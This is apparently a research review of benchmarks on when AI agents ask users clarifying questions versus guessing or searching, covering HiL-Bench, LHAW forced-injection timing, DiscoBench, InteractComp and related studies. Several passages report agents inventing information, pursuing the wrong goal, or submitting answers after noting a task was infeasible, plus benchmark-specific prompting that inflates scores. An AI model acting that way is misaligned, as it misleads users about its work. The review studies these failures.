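The OpenAI models usually acted confidently on false beliefs. On database tasks, these accounted for 76% to 88% of their reasoning errors. In one case, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 still used it to represent "stable economic conditions". In another, it had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind. Access to ask_human made little difference to these failures, because a model does not call it when it has already settled on an answer.

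Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong. It was the only model that wrote in its reasoning that a task was infeasible, and it sometimes submitted an answer anyway. The paper reports that it recognized it was stuck in 45% of its "alignment failures", the judge's category for pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. That figure comes from 20 database records in which Claude had no ask_human tool, although it could have reported the problem instead of submitting an answer. When it did have the tool, the figure was still 40%, or 8 of 20 records. These samples are small, but they suggest that Claude's problem was partly that it didn't act on its doubts, which a measure of its uncertainty alone would have missed.

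Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many broad questions on database tasks and responded strongly to the answers. Without the ask_human tool, it stalled in 28 of its 50 tool-use failures, exploring without ever running the decisive query. With the tool, it stalled in only 3 of 17. Calls with wrong details, such as the wrong column, fell from 19 to 14 but made up most of the remaining failures. Elfeki and colleagues describe this as a shift from stalling to incorrect action, but the share of incorrect calls grew mostly because stalling fell. On software tasks, access to ask_human did not reduce Gemini's stalling.

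### Training a model to ask

The researchers used reinforcement learning to test whether models could learn to ask better questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, separately on 120 database tasks and on 120 software tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. Each question that targeted a blocker added 0.3 to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also received the share of blockers it had found. For example, a model that found three of four blockers with six questions would receive 0.9 for the three hits, lose 0.3 for the three misses and receive 0.75 at the end, for a total of 1.35.

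The reward did not depend on solving the task, but the trained model solved more tasks, which is good evidence that the answers to its questions helped. Both precision and recall increased. Training on either database or software tasks also improved the model's questions on the other kind, though by less than training on that kind directly. With 30 test tasks per domain, one extra solved task raises the success rate by 3.3 percentage points.

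Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" rather than learning habits specific to one domain. Some evidence supports this. A model that had only learned to ask more questions would probably have lost precision. The reward also discouraged questions about facts in the code or database, because the tool treats them as irrelevant.

But the model could get the same results from a simpler habit of looking for undefined terms, missing thresholds and conflicting instructions, and asking about each one. This would raise both precision and recall, because the annotators created these kinds of gaps. It would also transfer between databases and software, since both sets of tasks use the same three types of blocker and the same tool. Every training task had at least three blockers, so the model never saw a task that needed no questions. The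 reward also encouraged asking. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.55 to the reward in total and a miss subtracts 0.1, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of success.

Separating the two explanations would require matched pairs of tasks. In one version of the racing task, the documentation would define a quick pit stop, and in the other only the user would know the definition. An agent that detects unresolvable uncertainty would check the documentation both times and ask only in the second version, while an agent with the simpler habit would ask in both. HiL-Bench has no tasks like the first version, because its rules exclude any blocker that a lookup would resolve. Its training results therefore show that a model can learn to ask better questions about what only the user can supply, but not whether it learned to distinguish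 those gaps from gaps it could fill with a lookup.

*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, gives a concrete example of this concern. It tested commercial coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, on HiL-Bench tasks. The instructions at first let an agent skip a question if it could resolve the matter from the codebase. When the researchers replaced this exemption with a rule that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough", Claude Code's success rate rose by 22%, apparently in relative terms.

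This rule can only help on HiL-Bench, because the codebase never contains the answer. In ordinary work, it would make an agent ask unnecessary questions whenever the project contains the answer, which was often the case in the coding sessions Liu and colleagues analyzed. A change that raises an agent's HiL-Bench score can therefore make the agent worse at deciding whether to look for an answer or ask for it.

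Trinh and colleagues also found that how often agents asked questions depended heavily on the software around the model. By default, the agents rarely used their built-in question tools, in some cases because the software discouraged or prevented questions after the planning stage. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of tasks by default. When it was told that it must ask or fail, and was also given the stricter rule about the codebase, it solved 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code improved only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions the researchers found.

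### Newer models

Scores on HiL-Bench have risen quickly. In early December 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 second at 77.3%, and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The same list has Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3%, but the paper's leaderboard gave it 24% for both kinds of task combined, so the set-up or scoring has probably changed. Comparisons within the current list are safer, and there the top score is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

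Newer models handle such tasks much better, but it is unclear from success rates alone how much of the gain comes from asking more and how much from knowing when to ask. Developers may have trained for this kind of test, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public and training on similar tasks improved the Qwen model.

Agents still solve fewer tasks when requirements are missing, though the gap has narrowed. According to Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the fully specified software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 but only 57% of the incomplete tasks in HiL-Bench. The comparison is loose because half of HiL-Bench consists of database tasks and the two benchmarks ran the model in different software.

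*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on building new software for a client. The 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, asks a simulated client as many questions as it chooses, and then writes the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%.

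The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 6% of tasks without contact with the client, 49% when it could ask questions, and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed 62% of the gap between no contact and complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. Both models did worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code.

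These conditions varied the agent's knowledge of what the client wanted and left the project files unchanged. They also provide little evidence about whether an agent would ask unprompted, since the instructions explicitly told it to clarify critical details. Even with that instruction, the agents stopped early, and by the end of a typical conversation the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

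Some of those omissions may have been reasonable. Without contacting the client, Luna still scored 41% on a separate test of what the software should do, using the request and the project files. Asking the client about requirements it could infer this way would have added little. SWE-Clar doesn't penalize such questions, so an agent could ask about everything, including what it could have read in the files, without lowering its score, whereas a real client might stop replying.

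## How the value of an answer changes as the work proceeds

In SWE-Clar, agents normally finished asking questions before they began to write code. Agents can often ask partway through a task, but by then some of the work may depend on a wrong guess, so the answer may be worth less. Comparing agents that ask early with agents that ask late is a poor way to measure this loss, because the two groups may also differ in how good their questions are.

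An experiment from May 2026 avoided this problem with a method called forced injection. The agent got an incomplete request and could not ask about it. At a fixed point in the run, the experimenters inserted a user message with the missing detail, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent received this answer whether or not it had noticed that anything was missing, so the experiment measured the value of the answer at each point separately from the agent's skill at asking.

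### Four kinds of missing detail

The tasks came from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which removes information from long tasks in a controlled way. A language model picks out the separate details in a complete request. For each detail, it rates how badly the task would fail if the agent used a wrong value and how easily the agent could guess the right one. The procedure then deletes one or two details, giving priority to those that matter most and are hardest to guess.

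Agents attempt each shortened task several times. The missing detail is "outcome-critical" if every attempt fails, "divergent" if the results vary, and "benign" if the agents reliably succeed. Pu and colleagues discard a case if the deletion only created a different task, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical and only 15 were benign. Agents succeeded 29.6% of the time when a detail was deleted, but only 19.2% of the time when it was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that agents confidently guess what a vague phrase means, but may notice when a detail is missing.

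LHAW divides the missing details into four kinds: goals, constraints, inputs and context. A goal specifies what the agent should produce, such as the format of a report, and a constraint is a condition the result must satisfy, such as a price limit. Missing goals and constraints are mostly intent uncertainty. An input is a file, database or other source that the agent has to use. A missing input is often environmental uncertainty, because the agent can list a folder to see what is there, although sometimes only the user knows which file she meant. Context includes company jargon and business rules, which are mostly user-held facts.

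The timing experiment varied which detail the request left out and when the agent learned it, but kept the files and tools the same. The tasks with missing goals were not matched with those with missing inputs, so a difference between their results could come from the tasks themselves.

### Success at each insertion point

The experiment used 84 tasks from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas supplied 36 short tasks that require choosing among many software tools, TheAgentCompany supplied 30 office tasks at a simulated software company, and SWE-Bench Pro supplied 18 software repairs. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 worked only on MCP-Atlas.

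Each model received the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average number of actions it took when given the complete request. For comparison, each model also worked with the complete request from the start, and with the incomplete request and no answer. There were 6,048 runs, three for each combination of task, model and condition. The table shows the percentage of task-model pairs in which at least one of the three runs succeeded.

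| Benchmark | Missing detail | Pairs | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 18 | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas | Constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 28 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| MCP-Atlas | Context | 5 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Goal | 21 | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
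| SWE-Bench Pro | Constraint | 31 | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Input | 24 | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Context | 12 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 75 |

The timing of the answer mattered most for goals in MCP-Atlas. The models solved 14 of 18 pairs when they learned the goal at the 10% point, 9 when they learned it at 30%, and 7 when they learned it at 70% or 90%, which is about the rate without any answer. Roughly three-quarters of the benefit was gone by the 30% point, which is only two actions after the 10% point in a ten-action task.

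The experimenters conclude that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway through a run. In MCP-Atlas, however, the advantage of having an answer over having none had shrunk from 13 percentage points to 3 by 30% of the way through, and 3 points is about one pair in 28. SWE-Bench Pro fits their conclusion better, with an advantage of 29 points at 30% and 16 points at 50%.

Some of the results are little help in judging timing because the models usually failed even with the complete request. This was true of missing constraints in MCP-Atlas and of most of TheAgentCompany. When an office task was missing its goal, the models succeeded 8% to 12% of the time across the five points at which the answer was supplied, compared with 12% without an answer and 20% with the complete request. When inputs were missing, they succeeded 21% to 25% of the time with an answer and 19% without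 one. No model solved an office task with a missing constraint under any condition.

The table of results shows that late answers can help, which contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at the 90% point raised success from 46% to 71%, and answers about the other three kinds of detail also helped at that point. Late answers may have done some harm in MCP-Atlas, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. When context was missing from the request in SWE-Bench Pro, the models did better without it than with the complete request.

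### The costs of asking too late and too early

One MCP-Atlas task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". The user wanted CSV, a plain table that spreadsheets can open. Without an answer, all three models produced JSON, a format meant mainly for programs. When they learned 10% of the way through the task that the user wanted CSV, they used it from the start. At 50%, two of the three had already built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format.

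An agent can export a file again after a late answer, but it can't undo having emailed the file to a client. A late answer can also lead an agent to introduce errors while correcting its earlier work. In an office task, the user wanted a budget report with all figures in thousands. Agents that learned this at the 50% point tried to convert their finished figures, and sometimes introduced rounding errors that lowered their partial scores below those of agents that never learned it.

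An agent that asks too early may ask the user for something it is about to see. Another MCP-Atlas task referred to "the customer database" without naming the table that held the records. Agents that weren't given the answer listed the tables, examined the columns and eventually found the right table. A question at the start would have spared them this work but taken the user's time. An agent may also not know what to ask until it has explored, as HiL-Bench found. Forced injection measures neither problem, because it supplies the answer without a question, so it can show the harm of waiting but hardly any of the benefit.

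The best time to ask depends on the agent's next action. The flight example uses invented losses of 5 for a question and 1 for a lookup. If the next file has a 40% chance of containing the answer, reading it first brings the average loss down from 5 to 4, which is 1 for the lookup plus 5 in the 60% of cases where the agent still has to ask. But suppose the next action is an edit that has a 50% chance of being wrong, and redoing it would add a loss of 20. Asking only after the edit adds an average loss of 10. An agent should usually finish quick, promising lookups before it asks, but ask before taking an action that depends on the answer and is hard to reverse.

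The benchmarks may differ because agents waste different amounts of work before they get the answer. The experimenters measured the share of an agent's actions before the answer that did not appear in its run with the complete request. In TheAgentCompany, this share rose from 0% at the first insertion point to 21.7% at the last. It started at 0% because any version of an office task begins with steps such as opening a browser and finding a page. In MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because they include exploration that taught the agent something useful.

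### When the agents asked by themselves

The experimenters also gave three models a tool for asking questions and let them decide when to use it, in 100 runs each on TheAgentCompany tasks. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its runs, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its runs, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

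If an agent should settle the goal within the first 10% of a run, GPT-5.2 asked 33 percentage points too late and Claude asked 40 points too late. Both asked within the period the experimenters recommend for questions about inputs. The 10% limit comes from MCP-Atlas, but the models asked these questions in TheAgentCompany, where the timing of an answer about the goal had no reliable effect, so there is little evidence that the delay hurt them.

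How often a model asks also varies with the set-up. When Pu and colleagues used the same warning with TheAgentCompany tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The two studies used different selections of tasks.

Pu and colleagues found few badly timed questions. They used a language model to look for mistakes in runs where the agent had asked a question. It flagged timing errors in 0% to 4% of runs, depending on the agent, and in 0% to 6% of those that failed. Poorly formulated questions, mostly several questions combined into one, appeared in 45% to 97% of runs, and questions about the wrong thing appeared in 35% to 47%.

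These figures probably understate timing problems because of how LHAW classifies mistakes. If an agent starts critical work before asking a necessary question, LHAW counts this as asking too little, and if it asks about something it could have found by exploring, as asking about the wrong thing. LHAW counts asking everything at the start as a timing error only if the agent asks at least three questions, and agents that asked any questions averaged fewer than two.

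### Late answers in other tests

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, inserted necessary information into 165 tasks on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 42%. Without the message, both solved about 14%. Zou and colleagues attribute the improvement in Opus to its ability to reuse earlier work and repair only what the message affected. (Their results for two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are identical at three of the four insertion points, which suggests a copying error.)

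The two Claude models worked on the same tasks, so the value of a late answer depends partly on the agent. The forced-injection study had argued that it depends mostly on the task, because early answers helped on largely the same tasks whichever model was used. This pattern was strongest in TheAgentCompany, which may be partly because some tasks there were too hard for every model.

A late answer can also fail because the model doesn't accept it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections while models were reasoning about mathematics and programming problems. Late corrections reduced accuracy by up to 60%. In many failures, the model treated the correction as doubtful and continued with the original problem. Adding a short note, written as if by the model, that the user had supplied the correction removed the loss on two easier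 sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder ones. The drop in MCP-Atlas may therefore have occurred partly because models didn't accept the inserted message, as well as because work was wasted.

### When a person has to answer

In forced injection, the answer arrives immediately, is always correct and takes nobody's time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analyze the case where the person is only sometimes available, with separate penalties for interrupting her, for using her time and for the delay. In their running example, a purchasing agent needs to know the latest acceptable delivery date. Suppose there is a 50% chance that old orders contain the date, one search would show whether they do, and the manager is available half the time. The penalty is 0.1 for a search and 1 each for an interruption, an answer and each period of delay.

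An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the manager has to answer 50% of the time. An agent that still has prices to calculate should ask immediately. If the manager is available, she answers while the agent calculates. If she isn't, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the date. The manager answers more often, 75% of the time, but the work finishes sooner. An agent with other work to do therefore has a reason to ask early, even about something it might have found itself. The analysis leaves out acting on a guess and, like forced injection, assumes that every answer is correct.

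Users may be less receptive to a question at the point in the task when the answer would be useful. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study in which an AI assistant approached software developers with a prompt 229 times. The developers engaged with 52% of the prompts that appeared when they were committing finished code, but only 31% of those that appeared after they had rejected an edit. Not all of these prompts were clarifying questions. Still, a question about the goal would come too late if the agent waited until the code was finished to ask it.

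Agents can ask far fewer questions and keep most of the benefit. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive. In 300 runs of each version, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Being able to ask raised its average partial score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and by 16.7 with the executive, so fewer than half the questions produced about two-thirds of the benefit.

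Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, found something similar with eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, in customer service and shopping tasks. They scored the demand on the user's attention, which rises with every question and rises more if the question is hard to read or unnecessary. Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced this score by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned without a limit. The burden also depended on more than the number of questions. When two conversations had the same number, human annotators agreed with the score 75% of the time about which one took more effort. A limit also makes timing more important, since an agent that uses its only question before examining its environment can't ask about a gap it discovers later.

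Answering questions can also make people check the result less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people review an AI assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, two-thirds of which broke a requirement the person had been given. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions for each decision. They spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, a plan for a new door lock could respect the user's wish to have someone install it but miss her one-week deadline. The recommendations also matched these participants' preferences better, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of a more personal answer. Forced injection would not detect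 either effect, because an automatic grader checks the agent's work equally strictly whether or not anyone has answered a question.

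## Search agents given an ambiguous question

An agent that can search the web may keep searching for information that only the user can provide. Suppose a user asks about an award-winning game from the Chinese company ZQ Game. A search finds three: *War of Resistance*, *Drawn Sword* and *Jingtian Zhanshen Online*. That search is useful because it shows that the description fits several games. Ten more searches might find other awards, or even a fourth game, but they can't reveal which game the user has in mind. She remembers that hers made a list of the ten most anticipated web games of 2012, and she would say so if the agent asked.

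Vague questions make agents search more widely. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave three research agents the same questions in complete form and with details removed, and left the search tools unchanged. When all the important details were missing, the agents retrieved more new documents but made no greater use of them in later searches. More of their search terms came from neither the user nor the documents, which suggests that the models were filling the gaps themselves.

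One complete question was about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. On questions with all the important details removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 13% to 18% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked at most 2% of the time.

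### Ambiguity in a chain of searches

The ZQ Game example comes from DiscoBench, a benchmark introduced in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026). Tao, Deng and colleagues, of Tencent Hunyuan and Tsinghua University, took questions that require several searches, each depending on the one before, and removed or altered a distinguishing detail at one to three of the steps. One original question named two awards. The rewritten version mentions an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games, says that it is the sequel to another game, and asks about an award-winning game from that other game's publisher, ZQ Game. Two Pathea games fit the first description and three ZQ games fit the second. An agent that picks the wrong one can keep searching without any sign that it made a mistake.

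(An agent that reads ahead could resolve the first of these gaps alone. The two Pathea games are *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, and only *Sandrock* is a sequel.)

The 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, contain 463 such gaps. In 38% of the gaps, a description fits several things. In 24%, the question doesn't specify the date or version, and in 11% it doesn't specify a criterion, such as whether "the top three beer festivals" means China's or the world's. The other 27% are false details that no search will match. A language model plays the user. It provides a prepared clue if the agent asks about the right point, and it ends the run at the first wrong answer.

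DiscoBench varies what the user has said and keeps the search tool the same. When five of the models received the original questions instead of the ambiguous ones, they did far better. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 40.8% to 81.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 35.5% to 74.4%.

Tao and colleagues tested eleven models with two prompts. They call one prompt neutral, but it tells the agent to ask when its searches can't identify a single answer, and not to ask for facts it could find by searching. Under this prompt, the models averaged between 0.07 questions per task (Qwen3.6-Max) and 0.84 (Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro), although the average task has 2.2 gaps. Many runs ended before the agent reached every gap, so the table below uses 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached. It leaves out Qwen, which reached too few, and GPT-5.4, which lost 37 questions to a usage-policy filter. All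 percentages refer to these steps, except those in the first column of figures.

| Model | Whole questions solved | Asked the user | Passed without asking, up to 3 searches | Passed without asking, over 3 searches | Passed after searching, then asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 59.6% | 66.7% | 56.5% | 96.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 48.6% | 57.1% | 55.3% | 98.6% |
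| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 32.2% | 63.2% | 50.8% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 31.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 97.8% |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 24.2% | 29.5% | 53.6% | 53.3% | 83.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4% | 28.1% | 53.3% | 48.9% | 92.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 25.4% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 91.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.4% | 23.3% | 54.9% | 52.5% | 91.2% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 Preview | 16.1% | 23.3% | 51.4% | 42.9% | 93.9% |

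Eight of the nine models did worse when they searched more than three times without asking than when they answered after three searches or fewer. The averages were 51.9% for the longer searches and 56.5% for the shorter ones, compared with 93.4% when the models searched and then asked. Tao and colleagues call the quicker answers "direct guesses", although the model may have searched up to three times first. They argue that an agent that keeps searching has often noticed several candidates, and fails because it doesn't ask a clarifying question.

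That is plausible, but the extra searches may not have caused the lower success rate, because agents probably search longest at the hardest steps. Some of the groups are also small. Gemini's 56.5%, for example, is 13 of 23 steps. It is safer to conclude that more searching didn't help, as one would expect if the web never contained the missing information. Step difficulty is less likely to explain the much larger difference between guessing and asking.

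Guessing becomes less reliable when a task has several ambiguous steps. An agent that passes each ambiguous step 56.5% of the time will pass three in a row only 18% of the time, compared with 81% at the success rate for asking. A correct final result can also come from a guess, as in τ-bench. *EgoUseBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate websites, includes a review of 78 successful runs on ambiguous requests. In 69 of them, the agent chose an item while at least two interpretations of the request were still possible.

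DiscoBench also has steps with a single answer that the agent can find by searching. These steps involve uncertainty about the environment, so the same task tests both kinds of uncertainty. In 79% to 95% of the steps where a model asked a question, the question addressed a real ambiguity. So the models seldom asked the user for something they could look up, and their main failing was asking too rarely. This is some evidence that they treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, although the steps are not matched pairs and the prompt told the agents when to ask.

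The second prompt includes a warning that most of the questions are deliberately vague and that the user has the missing details. It roughly doubled the number of questions Kimi asked, from 0.54 to 1.14 per task, and raised Kimi's accuracy from 29.4% to 35.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 also asked more questions, 1.05 per task instead of 0.58, but its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%. More reasoning also helped Doubao, which caught 47.3% of the ambiguous steps at high effort, compared with 37.2% at medium effort.

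Agents almost never asked before their first search. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), a benchmark of 518 questions based on queries to the search engine Baidu, the model instead asks one to three questions before the search starts. This can prevent wasted searches, but the model has to ask before it has seen any candidates.

### When the obvious answer is wrong

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of 210 questions, is designed so that the most natural guess is wrong. Annotators paired an obscure answer with a better-known one and wrote a question using only what the two share. One question describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile, often at over 100 miles an hour, while the other side tries to intercept it in the air. Baseball fits loosely, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport in which players strike a puck with a long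 rod. A simulated user has a description of Hornussen and can answer the agent's questions only with "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

The researchers tested 17 models with both searches and questions available, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 13.7%. They also ran eight of the models with only one of the two tools, or with the user's full description supplied at the start.

| Model | Search and questions | Share of turns spent asking | Search only | Questions only | Full description given |
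|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.7% | 30.9% | 9.5% | 25.2% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.7% | 11.6% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 11.1% | 7.3% | 12.4% | 70.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 10.0% | 15.0% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 10.8% | 7.3% | 15.7% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 7.1% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 53.4% |

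The full description raises accuracy greatly, so the models could usually find the answer once they knew what the user meant. More surprisingly, no model did worse in the "questions only" column, without the search tool, than with both tools, and the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.5 roughly doubled. Removing search changes the agent's access to the environment but not the details the user left unstated. With both tools, the models may have searched instead of asking, or the search results may have steered them toward the popular answer.

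An InteractComp question is visibly vague from the start, but in HiL-Bench agents needed access to the database to find out what to ask. Agents also need search on DiscoBench, where Gemini's accuracy halved to 19.9% without it.

Deng and colleagues then used 50 of the questions to test agents with more turns and with a required minimum number of clarifying questions. Allowing more turns had little effect. When the limit rose from 5 turns to 20, GPT-5 went from asking 1.1 questions on average to 1.9, and its accuracy rose from 14% to 20%. When it had to ask at least eight questions before answering, its accuracy reached 40%. Forced questions raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 8–10% to 16–24%, depending on the minimum, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 4–8% to 10–18%. GPT-4o mini, which already asked often, didn't improve, scoring 2–6% with forced questions and 4–8% when it could choose whether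 to ask. In a sample this small, each test question counts for two percentage points, but GPT-5's rise from 20% to 40% amounts to ten more correct answers.

The researchers conclude that the models were too confident to ask. This fits GPT-5, which answered confidently after little or no interaction in 70.5% of its failures, but not Claude Sonnet 4, which in 87.8% of its failures had asked and searched and still chose the wrong candidate. On the Hornussen question, one agent learned from the user that players hit a puck with sticks. It asked whether they played on ice, and the user didn't know. Three searches for puck sports returned only pages about hockey, and the agent answered "Ice Hockey" with 75% confidence.

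InteractComp can't show how often guessing fails in ordinary use, because most people who describe a sport like this probably do mean baseball, and because the annotators revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking.

Its models are also old by now, and forcing a model to ask questions did not help in a newer test. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) used 173 questions about company filings, such as "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" The figure for 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for the part that runs its apps. GPT-5 asked the user something in 98.8% of cases but gave the intended figure in only 20.2%. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% when it had to ask four rounds of questions and rose to 95.4% when it was given the intended reading. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% with search alone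 and 44% when it could also ask questions, and GPT-5.6 scored 36% and 30%.

These models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but still chose the wrong figure. The format may partly explain this, because here too the user could answer only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". People who did the task scored just 30%.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

A model that doesn't ask a clarifying question may have missed the ambiguity, or noticed it and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these possibilities using 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Ten older models answered the questions in one task and judged whether they were ambiguous in another, each with and without retrieved Wikipedia passages. The study therefore varied both uncertainty about the user's intent and the facts available to the models,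 but the models could not choose when to search.

The researchers sorted the ambiguities into six types, with a seventh for anything else. A question can leave out the date ("Who was the president?") or the country, which matters when a television series starts on different days in the United States and Britain. It can use a name that several people share, or the title of a work with several versions ("Who played Annie?"). It can be unclear about the level of detail, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", or its wording can have two meanings. Compared with human annotators, the models attributed ambiguity to shared names too often and to the level of detail too rarely.

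In the table, the first figure in each cell is without the passages and the second is with them.

| Model | Judged ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous: unambiguous questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% → 74.8% | 51.8% → 47.5% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% → 62.4% | 61.9% → 35.8% | 0.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
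| GPT-4 | 15.0% → 26.8% | 5.9% → 8.9% | 0.5% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% → 81.4% | 60.5% → 78.8% | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% → 48.0% | 49.2% → 28.7% | 0.5% → 0.2% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% → 44.9% | 41.4% → 20.5% | 0.7% → 0% | 0.2% → 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% → 64.0% | 30.4% → 29.6% | 2.3% → 0.3% | 0.2% → 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% → 63.3% | 61.6% → 38.6% | 4.9% → 2.4% | 5.4% → 0.5% |
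| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% → 56.0% | 68.2% → 39.3% | 1.9% → 1.0% | 2.8% → 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% → 69.4% | 63.3% → 57.2% | 0.3% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Without passages, GPT-4o recognized 80.3% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but asked for clarification on only 0.5% of them. The contrast is weaker than these figures suggest, because GPT-4o also called 61.9% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. Much of its apparent ability to recognize ambiguity was therefore a tendency to say "ambiguous" when the prompt raised the possibility. The prompt used to test whether models would ask for clarification also told them to answer directly, which gave them a reason not to ask.

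The evidence for such a gap is better in a related setting. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied mathematics and programming questions that have no valid answer. They found a signal in the models' internal activity that separated these questions from answerable ones before the models replied, yet the models often answered them anyway. Strengthening or weakening the signal changed how often the models pointed out the problem.

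Su and Cardie also found that retrieved passages made models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. The finding depends mainly on three models, because most of the models rarely asked even without passages. Without passages, Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification on roughly 28 ambiguous questions and 23 unambiguous ones. With passages, it asked on about 14 and 2. The share of its requests that were needed therefore rose from about 55% to 87%, but it asked for clarification on half as many ambiguous questions.

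### Why retrieved text might discourage questions

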